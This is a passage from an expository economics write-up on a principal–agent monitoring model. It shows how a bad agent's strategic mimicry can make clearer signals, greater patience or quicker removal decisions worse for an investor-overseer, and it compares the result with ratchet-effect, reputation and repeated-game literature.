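With λ = 2, ψ = 1.5 and u = c, the right side is 16. At r* = 1.467, the two different square roots on the left are 2.49 and 3.65, so the left side is 1.467 × 6.14 + 2 × 3.49, which is also 16. An agent with a discount rate of 1.467 or more, who values a payoff one year away at 23% of its size or less, never mimics. The agent in the example, with a rate of 0.5, values it at 61% and is well inside the range where mimicry is worthwhile.

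Anything that makes mimicry more rewarding raises r*, so agents who are less patient also mimic. If the cost of mimicry doubles to c = 2, r* falls to about 1.02. If chances to remove the agent come once a year instead of twice, r* falls to about 0.98, because the agent has less need to protect a relationship that is hard to end. As these chances become ever more frequent, r* rises towards 13.5. A clearer signal also raises r*, so it can lead a passive agent to mimic.

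The overseer's discount rate and her payoffs from removal do not appear in the equation. They affect the agent only through her cutoff, and moving the cutoff shifts his plan without changing his temptation.

### Good results before removal

Outsiders can see the start-up's figures but not its type or its mimicry. Given the investor's belief, expected average growth is μ(1 − p + pa). If the bad type is passive, this becomes μ(1 − p), so performance should look worse as suspicion grows.

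Mimicry can reverse this. As p rises towards the cutoff, the start-up is more likely to be bad, which lowers expected performance, but a bad start-up also mimics a good one more, which raises it. In the example, expected performance falls from 0.90μ at p = 0.1 to a low of 0.76μ at about p = 0.35, then climbs to 0.91μ at the cutoff. An investor about to give up on the company therefore expects slightly better performance than when she was 90% sure it was good. Beyond the cutoff, expected performance falls sharply, to 0.37μ by p = 0.633.

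By Theorem 2, this pattern always appears when the agent is patient enough to mimic at all, provided that chances to remove the agent come often enough. If those chances are rare, expected performance either has the same shape or falls throughout, and it always has the same shape if the agent is sufficiently patient. Because the belief moves without jumps, a start-up that begins with a good reputation and ends up losing its funding must pass through the stretch where expected performance rises.

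The investor can grow more suspicious while the figures are good, because her belief responds to the difference between the figures and what she expected. At p = 0.5 she expects growth of 0.82μ, because she knows that a bad start-up would be mimicking hard. Growth of 0.7μ then counts against the founders. If she expected no mimicry, she would forecast 0.5μ, and the same growth would count in their favour.

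Ekmekci and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three companies. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, reported selling 470% more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Its share price fell by 75% in April 2020, after suspicions about its sales data and then an admission that the data were fabricated. Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014, when the true figure was about $100,000. WeWork, which rents out office space, expanded to more than 86 cities in 32 countries despite growing doubts that it could make a profit. In September 2019 it delayed its stock market listing, and its valuation then fell by 90%.

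The paper describes these cases only as consistent with the theorem. They could not test it, since all three companies became famous by collapsing. To test whether strong figures precede removal more often than the alternative would predict, one would also need the companies that reported strong figures under suspicion and turned out to be sound, and a measure of what investors believed at the time.

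The cases also fit the model unevenly. In the model, the investor knows how much mimicry to expect from a bad start-up and discounts the figures to match. But a company that overstates its revenue a thousandfold presumably hopes that investors will believe the number. WeWork's new offices were more than a signal, because they were real and opening them used up investors' money. An overseer whose resources the agent spends on mimicry has a reason to dislike it even when it doesn't mislead her about his type.

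## Working out what a clearer signal is worth

The example in the last section had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5. Suppose the investor now gets better reports, with fewer counting errors and less seasonal noise, so that ψ rises and nothing else changes. She still gets two chances a year on average to pull out, both discount rates are 0.5, and u and c are both 1. She starts out believing with probability p = 0.4 that the start-up is bad.

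Her benchmarks need adjusting, because even an investor who knows the truth has to wait for a chance to act on it. If her discount rate is r₂, a payoff of 1 at the next chance is worth λ/(r₂ + λ) today. Here that is 2/2.5, or 0.8, so her full-information value is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Her no-information value is still 0, since she would keep the start-up at p = 0.4. At any finite precision, as Ekmekci and colleagues observe, her value is strictly between the two, because she always learns something but never everything at once.

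### One example at several levels of precision

Solving the model's equations at different values of ψ gives these figures:

| Precision ψ | Value to the overseer if the bad type never mimicked | Mimicry at the cutoff | Speed of learning at the cutoff, ψ(1 − a) | Overseer's cutoff | Value to the overseer with a strategic bad type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.033 |
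| 1.0 | 0.091 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.068 |
| 1.5 | 0.142 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.049 |
| 2.0 | 0.181 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| 3.0 | 0.232 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Limit | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Up to a precision of about 0.53, the bad type never mimics. His behaviour doesn't depend on ψ in this range, so Blackwell's theorem applies and a clearer signal can only help.

When the signal's precision ψ rises above 0.53, the founder of a bad start-up starts to mimic, but the investor's value keeps rising until ψ is about 1. There she gets 0.068, roughly a fifth of the full-information value. So a better signal can be worth having even if it provokes mimicry. Beyond that point, her value falls quickly. At ψ = 3 she gets about 1% of the full-information value, whereas she would get nearly three quarters of it if founders of bad start-ups didn't respond.

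The best precision depends on the overseer's initial belief. If that belief is 0.5, her value peaks at 0.11, out of a possible 0.4, when the precision is about 0.9.

In the pass/fail test, the value dropped to 0 as soon as accuracy passed the point where mimicry became worthwhile. Here the value declines gradually, even though all bad types have the same costs, because founders can mimic a little at some beliefs and a lot at others.

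### Why mimicry catches up with precision

The speed of learning is ψ(1 − a), in which ψ is the direct gain from a clearer signal and 1 − a is what the bad type's response leaves of it. The last section gave the condition that holds wherever he mimics, c = ψ²(1 − a) × S, where S is the amount his present value drops when the log-odds that he is bad rise by one unit. Dividing both sides by ψS gives the speed of learning directly:

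ψ(1 − a) = c/(ψS)

If S stayed the same, doubling the precision would halve the speed of learning. With a clearer signal, each unit of mimicry raises the founders' reputation by more. They therefore want to mimic more, until the investor expects so much mimicry that good figures hardly impress her.

S does change, and in different directions at different beliefs. At p = 0.4 it falls from about 0.76 to 0.59 as ψ goes from 1.5 to 3, which softens the effect, but the speed of learning still drops from 0.88 to 0.57. At the cutoff S rises from 2.67 to about 30. When the signal is very clear, founders just below the cutoff can expect to keep their funding for a very long time, while those just above it risk quick exposure and removal within months. Founders will give up almost anything to stay below the cutoff, so learning nearly stops there.

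### What happens as the noise disappears

These figures come from one set of parameters, and with others a clearer signal keeps helping. In Theorem 3, Ekmekci and colleagues distinguish the two cases by letting ψ grow without limit. Which case applies depends on how the bad type would fare if the overseer identified him at once.

A bad type whom she has identified has no reason to mimic. He collects u + c a year until her next chance to remove him, which has a present value of (u + c)/(r₁ + λ), where r₁ is his discount rate. If he instead mimics for ever and keeps his place for ever, he gets u/r₁. (The paper multiplies both by r₁, which turns them into the equivalent steady yearly incomes, r₁(u + c)/(r₁ + λ) and u.) He prefers being found out if

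r₁(u + c) > u(r₁ + λ)

The term r₁u appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves r₁c > λu, or λ < r₁c/u.

As the signal becomes ever clearer, the overseer's payoff rises toward the full-information value if chances to remove the agent are rarer than this threshold, and falls back toward the no-information value if they are more frequent. Both results hold for every initial belief, but the theorem does not cover a removal rate exactly at the threshold.

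In the example the threshold is 0.5 × 1/1 = 0.5, or one chance every two years on average. (A graph caption in the 2021 version gives 0.25 for these parameters, but the theorem's formula and its proof give 0.5.) The investor has two chances a year, well above the threshold. At that rate, being found out would be worth 0.8 to the founders, less than the 2 they get from lasting mimicry. If she could act only once in ten years, being found out would be worth 2/0.6, or about 3.3, so they would rather take the extra income and let her discover the truth.

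We can make the same comparison by holding λ at 2 and varying the agent's discount rate, r₁. With u = c, the theorem's condition becomes r₁ > 2 for the full-information value and r₁ < 2 for the no-information value. When r₁ is exactly 2, being found out and mimicking for ever are both worth 0.5. A less patient agent may still mimic, but he never does so above a critical rate r*. As the signal becomes perfect, r* approaches λ(2u/c + 1), which is 6 here.

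| Agent's discount rate | Behaviour when the signal is almost perfect | Value to the overseer at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Mimics almost fully at and below the cutoff | Close to 0 |
| Between 2 and 6 | Mimics somewhat, but she soon finds him out | Close to 0.32 |
| Above 6 | Never mimics | Close to 0.32 |

An agent with a discount rate between 2 and 6 can't hide because there is a limit to how much he mimics. He can always stop mimicking and collect u + c until the next chance, so his present value never falls below what he would get if he were found out. Ekmekci and colleagues use this lower bound to show that his mimicry never exceeds a fixed level, however clear the signal is. That level is 0.6 at a discount rate of 3 and one third at a rate of 4. When it is 0.6, the speed of learning is at least 0.4ψ, which grows without bound as ψ does.

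### Learning that never changes a decision

An overseer facing a patient agent keeps learning as the signal becomes perfect, but her payoff falls to the no-information value because nothing she learns changes what she does.

When the removal rate is above the threshold, her cutoff moves down as the signal gets clearer, towards the belief at which removal and retention are equally good (one half in the example). Below that belief, the speed of learning settles at a finite level, which is lower the closer she is to pulling out. For the investor it approaches about 0.55 at p = 0.4, 0.32 at p = 0.45 and 0.09 at p = 0.49. So at p = 0.4, she learns about as fast from an almost perfect signal when founders mimic as she would from a signal with ψ = 0.55 if they were passive.

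Her belief keeps moving as long as it is between 0 and one half, so in the long run it must approach one of those two values. Its average must stay at 0.4, so it goes to 0 with probability 0.2 and to one half with probability 0.8. Among 1,000 start-ups, of which 400 are bad, she eventually clears 200 good ones. The other 800 are half good and half bad, and she can't tell them apart. She would have kept the 200 anyway, and removing the 800 would gain her nothing on average.

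If she starts above one half, her belief moves almost at once either to 1 or to about one half. Suppose p = 0.7. With probability 0.4 the signal exposes a bad type and her belief jumps to 1, and with probability 0.6 it falls to about one half, where it almost stops. (These average to the starting belief, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.) Removing an exposed bad type at the next chance is worth 0.8 to her, and she gains nothing from removing an agent when her belief is one half, so her expected gain with the signal is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Without any signal she would have removed every agent at the next chance, which is worth 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3), also 0.32. Knowing the type would have brought her 0.56. The signal lets her identify more than half of the bad types with near certainty, but she would have removed them without it.

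This is a stronger version of the result in the pass/fail test, where a fail moved the overseer's belief to exactly one half. In both models, the bad type mimics the good type just enough to keep the evidence from justifying a change of mind.

### The argument behind the theorem

The proof for frequent removal chances relies on what Ekmekci and colleagues call the Learning Lemma. By this lemma, for any range of beliefs that excludes 0 and 1, once the signal is close enough to perfect, the overseer's belief spends almost no time at points in that range where the bad type mimics noticeably less than fully.

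A rough calculation shows why. Suppose ψ is 100 and the founders mimic at an intensity of 0.9, so that ψ(1 − a) is 10. If the start-up is bad, the log-odds then rise by an average of ½ × 10² = 50 a year. Going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 requires a rise of 2.2, which takes about 16 days, so even 90% mimicry provides very little cover when the signal is this clear.

The lemma holds for any behaviour that depends only on the current belief, whether or not it is an equilibrium. It resembles a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, in which the noise stays fixed and, in the long run, either the overseer learns the agent's type or the agent's behaviour approaches full mimicry. In the Learning Lemma the noise vanishes, so one of these two outcomes must also occur over short periods.

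The proof then goes through three steps.

1. **The bad type's payoff.** Below the cutoff, his present value approaches u/r₁, which is 2 in the example. It can't stay above 2. Wherever he mimics almost fully he earns about 1 a year, and wherever he doesn't, the lemma says that the belief moves on almost at once. If it moves into the removal region and he is exposed, he gets only 0.8. His value can't settle below 2 either. Mimicry would let him prolong the relationship while still earning 1 a year, and he would want so much of it that he could no longer be indifferent, as equilibrium requires.

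2. **The length of the relationship.** By the lemma, he mimics almost fully nearly all the time, so his income is close to 1 a year. At a discount rate of 0.5, an income of 1 a year has a present value of 2 only if it goes on practically for ever. Removal must therefore be so distant that its discounted effect vanishes. The good type, whose signals are at least as favourable, can expect removal to be just as remote.

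3. **The overseer's payoff.** She gets a payoff only when she removes someone, so below her cutoff the relationship becomes worth almost nothing to her. Suppose her cutoff stayed at 0.55. At p = 0.52 she would be passing up chances to remove the agent in return for a prospect worth close to 0. Removal at the next chance would be worth 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.032, so she would do better to take it. The cutoff must therefore fall to one half, where her value is 0.

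The overseer's value is convex in her belief p, so above p = 0.5 it can't exceed the straight line from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.8 at p = 1. That line is her value with no information, and she can always get at least that much by ignoring the signal. Her value above p = 0.5 therefore equals her no-information value, and the signal is worth nothing to her there.

### When more noise helps

If removal chances are more frequent than the threshold, the overseer's payoff approaches the no-information value both when the signal is almost pure noise and when it is almost perfect, and is strictly higher in between. This gives the first corollary, that for every initial belief some signal is better for her than a clearer one. In the example, she gets 0.068 from a signal with ψ = 1 and 0.003 from one with ψ = 3.

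Ekmekci and colleagues conclude that venture capitalists may do better with start-ups in volatile markets, and that rules requiring very detailed disclosure could hurt the investors they are meant to protect. In the abstract of the published version, they state the result as a possibility, writing that too much transparency "can inhibit learning and harm the principal".

That wording is about as strong as the theorem allows. The theorem compares the extremes, and the paper gives no formula for the best precision. The corollary doesn't establish that an overseer's value has a single peak, though it appears to have one in the example. An investor choosing between two reports of intermediate precision would need to know how much it costs founders to inflate their figures and how much they value staying funded. If she starts at p = 0.4, a more precise signal would help her if her current one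 is at ψ = 0.5 but hurt her if it is at 1.5.

As in the pass/fail test, the loss is complete only if every bad type can mimic. If one in four bad start-ups couldn't, an almost perfect signal would expose them immediately. Those start-ups make up 10% of all start-ups when p = 0.4, so removing them would be worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08.

Economists had already found other ways that better information can do harm. Ekmekci and colleagues point to earlier results on insurance markets, on workers who try to impress future employers, and on teams. In insurance, if people learn who will suffer a loss before they have bought cover, they can no longer share the risk. In monitoring, by contrast, the information would be valuable if the agent ignored it.

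The theorem also holds the signal fixed for the whole relationship, whereas Cetemen and Dilmé let the overseer adjust her test as her belief changes.

### When slower decisions help

The second corollary concerns the rate λ at which the overseer gets chances to act. When the signal is very clear, less frequent chances can raise her payoff, even though they delay the gain from removing a bad type.

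With an almost perfect signal and the example's other numbers, the investor's value at p = 0.4 depends on λ as follows:

| Average wait for a chance to remove | Rate λ | Does the signal reveal the type? | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | Yes, and the bad type never mimics | 0.07 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | Yes, despite some mimicry | 0.13 |
| 2.5 years | 0.4 | Yes, despite some mimicry | 0.18 |
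| 6 months | 2 | Not enough to change her decision | 0 |
| 1 month | 12 | Not enough to change her decision | 0 |

As long as λ is below 0.5, quicker action helps in the ordinary way, and her value climbs towards 0.2. Once λ passes 0.5, it collapses. An investor whose board can act every two and a half years on average does better than one whose board can act every month, because founders facing the slow board don't mind so much if it finds them out. They can count on a few years of funding without the expense of inflating their figures. (Below a rate of one sixth, they don't inflate them at all, whatever the precision.)

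Ekmekci and colleagues describe the delay as a way to commit to not ending the relationship too soon. This works only if the investor can't choose to act sooner. If she could meet the founders every month and only intended to wait two years, she would want to act as soon as the signal showed that the start-up was bad. Founders of bad start-ups would expect this and mimic good ones. For the same reason, she may not want to remove causes of delay, such as a thin market for her shares, even if doing so cost her nothing.

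The benefit of delay is larger for an overseer who would otherwise keep the agent, because one who starts out suspicious already gains something by acting quickly without any information. At p = 0.7, a removal rate just under 0.5 gives the suspicious overseer nearly 0.35, compared with 0.32 at two chances a year. But if she gets more than three and a half chances a year, removing every agent at the first chance is worth more than 0.35, so she does better that way even though she learns nothing useful.

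## How patient the agent and the overseer are

In the pass/fail test, the value of staying was a fixed number, B. But founders who keep their funding benefit from it for years, so B depends on how heavily they discount those years. Suppose that staying is worth 1 per period from the next period on, and that mimicry costs c = 1, or one period's income. The *discount factor* δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. If a period lasts a year, δ = e^(−r), where r is the discount rate, so a patient player has a δ close to 1. Adding up the future income gives

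B = δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

The bad type starts to mimic when the accuracy passes (1 + c/B)/2. Here c/B is (1 − δ)/δ, so the threshold simplifies to 1/(2δ).

At p = 0.4, the overseer has no use for a test with an accuracy below 0.6. If δ is below 1/2, the threshold is above 1, so the bad type never mimics and greater precision never hurts her. If δ is above 5/6, the threshold is below 0.6, and no level of precision helps her. If δ is between 1/2 and 5/6, greater precision helps her between 0.6 and the threshold, where the test is worth 1/(2δ) − 0.6. Above the threshold, the test's value drops to 0.

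| Discount factor δ | Discount rate, if a period is a year | Value of staying, B | Accuracy above which the bad type mimics | Highest value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.83 | 0.18 | 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.56 | 0 |

δ depends as much on the length of a period as on the founders' temperament. At a discount rate of 0.5 a year, δ is 0.61 for a yearly period, and the investor can use a test with an accuracy of up to 0.82. If a period lasts three months and mimicry costs only three months' income, the same founders have a δ of 0.88, and no test is useful to her.

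The overseer's patience doesn't affect this example, because she decides once, right after the result. In a long relationship, her patience matters too.

### Making one side patient at a time

Ekmekci and colleagues study what happens in their continuous-time model as the discount rates fall towards zero while the signal stays equally noisy.

Suppose only the overseer becomes more patient. Her discount rate doesn't affect how hard the bad type mimics at his peak, so the signal stays informative at every belief, and she loses less by waiting for it. Ekmekci and colleagues find that her cutoff rises towards 1 and her payoff towards the full-information value. In their example, where both discount rates are 0.5, the signal is worth 0.049 to her at p = 0.4. Solving the model again with her rate at 0.05 gives a value of about 0.26, out of a possible 0.39, and raises her cutoff from 0.56 to 0.80.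 Because the cutoff is higher, the founders start scrambling to save their reputation later, at a belief of about 0.42 instead of 0.2, so she learns at full speed for longer.

If the agent becomes more patient but the overseer does not, the result reverses. He cares more about keeping his place and less about what he loses by mimicking this year, so his mimicry approaches full intensity at and below her cutoff. The cutoff falls to the belief at which removal and retention are equally good for her, and the signal becomes worthless to her. With his discount rate at 0.05 and hers still at 0.5, the signal is worth less than 0.001.

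### When both become patient

If both discount rates fall together, the overseer is more willing to wait for information and the agent is more eager to hide it. By Theorem 4 of the paper, the overseer's payoff converges to the no-information value if the ratio of the two rates converges to any positive number. The same happens if the agent's rate falls faster than the overseer's.

The example shows how quickly this sets in. Both players have the same discount rate in each row of the table, and the overseer starts at p = 0.4.

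| Discount rate of both | Mimicry at the cutoff | Overseer's cutoff | Value to the overseer | Full-information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.043 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.077 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.049 | 0.320 |
| 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.356 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.381 |

A little patience helps the overseer. At a discount rate of 2 the agent is passive, and halving the rate nearly doubles her value even though he starts to mimic. Each further reduction in the rate lowers her value.

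The agent's motive outweighs the overseer's because patience increases what he can gain but not what she can. It makes her willing to wait to remove a bad type, but removing him is never worth more than 1 to her. A bad type who keeps his place by mimicking for ever gets u/r₁, which is 2 at a discount rate of 0.5, 20 at 0.05 and 200 at 0.005, while mimicry still reduces his payoff by 1 a year. He therefore mimics harder near the cutoff as he becomes more patient. When both rates fall from 0.5 to 0.25, she loses half as much per year by waiting, but her belief at the cutoff drifts almost 400 times more slowly.

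Making both players more patient is like giving less patient players a clearer signal and quicker decisions, and both of those changes encourage mimicry. This is because the model doesn't fix the unit of time. If we measure time in quarters of the old unit, the discount rates and λ fall to a quarter of their old values, while ψ halves because the noise grows only with the square root of time. For example, two players who both have a discount rate of 0.125, with ψ = 1.5 and one chance every two years, are in exactly the same position as players with a rate of 0.5, ψ = 3 and two chances a year. The signal is worth 0.003 to the overseer in both cases.

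The best precision falls accordingly, from about 1 in the original example to about 0.5 for the players with a rate of 0.125 and one chance every two years. More patience also lowers the highest accuracy the overseer can use in the pass/fail test.

Theorem 4 holds no matter how often the overseer can act. In the result for very clear signals, the signal became useless only if the removal rate was above r₁c/u, a threshold that falls to zero as the agent becomes patient. Theorem 4 also doesn't depend on continuous time, since two of its authors, Ekmekci and Maestri, had already found the same result in a model with separate periods.

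A very patient bad type's payoff depends on the overseer's initial belief. In the example, if p starts at 0.49, he can expect to keep his place almost forever and earn u a year. If p starts at 0.51, the overseer removes him so soon that his average income over his long horizon is zero. A good type who starts at 0.51 also loses his place, because it isn't profitable for her to wait for the evidence that would clear him.

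### The ratchet effect

Ekmekci and colleagues describe Theorem 4 as a strong form of the *ratchet effect*, in which an agent hides information because the overseer would later use it against him. The idea comes from the study of planned economies. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory that does well this year earns a higher reward now but faces a harder target next year, so its managers must weigh the reward against the harder target.

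Weitzman took the rule for revising targets as given. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) lets the planner choose a new scheme each period, using everything it has learned from the factory's output. The factory is either productive or unproductive, and only its managers know which. In the second of two periods, the planner leaves an unproductive factory with no profit, and a productive one makes a profit only if the planner isn't sure that it is productive. So the managers of a productive factory may hold back output in the first period to make it look unproductive.

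Whether they do so depends on a comparison like the one in the pass/fail test. Suppose the bonus is 1 per unit of output, and producing y units costs y²/4 in a productive factory and y²/2 in an unproductive one. The productive factory does best by making 2 units, which earns it 2 − 1 = 1 before any fixed charge. The unproductive factory does best by making 1 unit. If the productive factory also makes only 1 unit, it earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is 0.25 less than it could have earned. Suppose this convinces the planner that the factory is unproductive. The planner then offers the same bonus in the second period, with a fixed charge of 0.5, which is all of an unproductive factory's profit. The productive factory makes 0.5 after the charge, but would have made nothing if it had revealed itself. Concealment is therefore tempting when 0.5δ is more than 0.25, which means δ is above one half.

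Freixas and colleagues prove that there are three cases in general. If the discounted future gain from hiding is too small, the productive factory reveals itself. If the gain is large enough even when the planner knows that productive factories are hiding, the factory always hides. In between, it hides with some probability, for the same reason that the bad type randomizes in the pass/fail test. The planner may respond by raising the first-period bonus above the level that would be best in a single period, since a factory usually then loses more by holding back. So the ratchet effect can hurt the planner even when no factory hides.

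Impatience protects the planner in this two-type model, but the protection disappears if ability varies continuously. In Laffont and Tirole (1985), *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, a regulator pays a firm according to its reported costs, which depend on its efficiency and on its managers' hidden effort. Whatever scheme the regulator offers in the first period, the firms never fully reveal their efficiency. If they did, each firm would make no profit in the second period, so it would choose its first-period costs to maximize its first-period profit. Near that maximum, a small change barely lowers profit. A firm that imitates one that is less efficient by a small amount d therefore loses an amount of order d² now, but gains an amount proportional to d later, because the regulator underestimates its efficiency. If d is 0.01, the loss is around 0.0001 and the gain around 0.01, so even a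 firm that discounts the second period heavily would want to imitate the less efficient one.

A productive factory deceives the overseer by doing worse than it could, to avoid a harder target, whereas a bad start-up does so by doing better than it naturally would, to avoid removal. In both cases, the overseer can't promise to ignore what she learns. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator who could make that promise would offer the same scheme in both periods, and the ratchet effect would disappear.

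Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* has a result closer to Theorem 4. A firm that can commit only to short-term contracts employs a worker who privately knows how productive he is. As both become very patient, the outcome depends on the firm's initial belief. If the firm thinks the worker is unlikely to be productive, it offers a contract that both types accept and never learns which type he is. If it thinks he is likely to be productive, it removes the unproductive type at the start. In the second case the firm separates the types, while the very patient overseer in Theorem 4 either keeps both or removes both. She cannot offer contracts and can only keep or remove the agent.

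### Reputations that a patient player can build

Economists who study reputation usually ask how much the informed player gains rather than how much the other side learns. A small game from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson illustrates their results. We can read it as a supplier choosing high or low quality for each of a long series of customers, each of whom buys once and places either a large or a small order.

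| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Supplier 2, customer 3 | Supplier 0, customer 2 |
| Low quality | Supplier 3, customer 0 | Supplier 1, customer 1 |

Low quality always earns the supplier 1 more than high quality. If the game is played only once, customers expect low quality and place small orders, so he gets 1. If he could publicly commit to high quality, they would place large orders and he would get 2. This is his *Stackelberg payoff*, the most he could get by publicly committing to one action.

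Now suppose customers think there is a 10% chance that the supplier is committed to always delivering high quality. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves that even a small chance of such commitment guarantees a patient player nearly his Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium. An ordinary supplier can imitate the committed one. Customers place small orders only if they think high quality is no more likely than low. If they then see high quality, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the supplier is committed, from 0.1 to at least 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. After at most three such deliveries, they must expect high quality and place large orders. Three periods of small orders at the start leave him with an average payoff of 1.46 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 1.94 at 0.99. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies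 are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extends the result to customers who see only a noisy signal of quality.

Theorem 4 agrees with this when the reputation starts on the right side of one half. A patient bad type gets u, the payoff he would get if he could commit to mimicking forever and the overseer kept him. The agent's success is compatible with the overseer's failure to learn, because Fudenberg and Levine's bound concerns the agent's payoff and Theorem 4's no-information result concerns the overseer's.

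Above one half, the bad type gets nothing, even though the overseer still gives some probability to his being a good type. In the supplier's game any positive probability was enough for the bound to hold, but the bound doesn't apply here because the overseer's problem differs from the customers' in two ways. She can end the relationship, so he may never get the chance to surprise her three times. And she cares about his type as well as his behaviour. A customer who is sure of getting high quality doesn't mind whether the supplier is committed to it or only imitating, whereas an investor who knew that a bad start-up would imitate a good one for ever would still want her money back.

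### Reputations that fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. If customers see quality only through a noisy signal, an ordinary supplier can't keep a reputation for high quality forever. Customers eventually learn almost surely that he is ordinary, and play returns to an equilibrium of the game without uncertainty about his type.

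The supplier's reputation wears down because customers observe quality with noise, so a single bad delivery looks like bad luck. As their belief settles, each new signal changes it less. An occasional lapse then barely hurts his reputation, and he gives in to the temptation. Over time, the lapses lower his average quality enough for customers to notice. If customers saw quality perfectly, a single bad delivery would give him away, and fear of that could keep him honest permanently.

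The three results hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial belief and let the supplier become more patient. Cripps and colleagues, who explain this difference, fix his patience and study what happens in the very long run. A patient supplier can benefit from his reputation for so long that its eventual loss hardly affects his discounted payoff.

Theorem 4 also lets the players become more patient, so it concerns discounted payoffs, not the distant future. At any given discount rate, the bad type's mimicry stays below full intensity, and the overseer would eventually learn his type if she kept watching and never removed him. At the cutoff in the example, assuming mimicry stays at its peak, the log-odds that the agent is bad take about 32 years on average to rise by one unit if the discount rate is 0.5, and about 12,000 years if it is 0.25. Someone who discounts at 0.25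 gives almost no weight to anything after the first few decades.

So the investor learns less from a long record alone than she might hope. How much she learns from ten years of reports depends on how much the founders had to lose during those years.

### Repeated games without hidden types

Economists usually see patience and precise monitoring as helpful. In the theory of repeated games, players with no hidden type, such as partners who are each tempted to leave the work to the others, try to sustain cooperation. To do so, they must be able to detect shirking and care enough about the future for the threat of punishment to deter it.

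Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that a more informative public signal, in Blackwell's sense, enlarges the set of payoffs that equilibria of such a game can support. Unlike the overseer in the pass/fail test, the partners can treat a sharp signal as if it were a blurred one. Many plans of future play can be equilibria, including one that responds only to the blurred result, since each partner does best to follow it if the others do. The partners won't necessarily choose a better equilibrium when the signal improves, because Kandori's result covers only what they could achieve.

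Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that partners can gain if they receive the same signals later, in batches. Suppose that results are bad 10% of the time if everyone works and 30% of the time if one partner shirks, and that shirking gains him g. If the partners review results every period, a punishment of 5g after a bad result is just enough to deter him, because shirking raises the probability of a bad result by 0.2. But even when everyone works, the partners are punished 10% of the time, so each loses 0.5g per period on average.

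Now let them see results only every two periods and punish only when both are bad. Shirking once raises the probability of punishment from 1% to 3%, so the punishment must be 50g. Honest partners suffer it 1% of the time, which again costs 0.5g on average, but now for two periods instead of one. The delay is essential, because a partner who already knew that the first result was good could shirk in the second period without risk. Patience is essential too, since a punishment of 50g has to come out of the future benefits of the partnership. (The arithmetic ignores discounting within the two periods.)

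Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give an exact limit on how far precision can make up for impatience. In any equilibrium of a repeated game,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs]

The left side is what a player would gain in a typical period by deviating from the plan. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a pass/fail signal of accuracy q, it equals (2q − 1)²/(q(1 − q)), which is 0.04 at an accuracy of 0.55 and 0.17 at 0.6. The variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of the relationship. If the variance is 1 and δ is 0.9, a signal with an accuracy of 0.55 can deter only deviations that gain at most 0.6. Raising the accuracy to 0.6 doubles this limit to 1.2. Raising δ to about 0.974 while keeping the accuracy at 0.55 would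 have the same effect.

Precision and patience are thus substitutes, and cooperation depends on how detectability compares with the discount rate. If the discount rate is far larger than detectability, cooperation is impossible. If it is far smaller and everyone sees the same signals, the partners can, under some conditions on the signals, sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than not cooperating. In later work on large groups, *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) finds a similar limit. Cooperation fails if the information the signals can carry about behaviour, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate.

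In the start-up model, too, the outcome depends on the ratio of ψ² to the discount rate and on how often the overseer can act. When the ratio is high, it is worthwhile for a player to give up something today so that others treat him better later. A partner gives up the gain from shirking, and the other partners benefit from his work. The founders of a bad start-up give up c to produce figures that are worth nothing to the investor.

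## Whether the overseer gains from good behaviour itself

A weak employee who wants to pass for a strong one may work harder. His employer gets the extra work, so she may not mind much that she can no longer tell him from a strong employee. The investor in the start-up, by contrast, earned nothing from the users that founders bought with promotions. An overseer who values the conduct itself has two aims. *Selection* is keeping good types and removing bad ones. *Discipline* is getting good conduct from the agent while he holds his position, whatever his type.

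Suppose that in the pass/fail test the overseer also values discipline, gaining g each time a bad type mimics a good one, where removing a bad type is worth 1. The equilibrium doesn't change, because the bad type has already done the work when she decides whether to keep him. At an accuracy of 0.75, bad types don't mimic, so she gets 0.15 from selection and nothing from discipline. At 0.9, selection is worth 0, but 93.75% of bad types mimic. These mimics make up 0.4 × 0.9375 = 0.375 of all agents, so discipline is worth 0.375g. She therefore prefers the clearer test if g is above 0.4.

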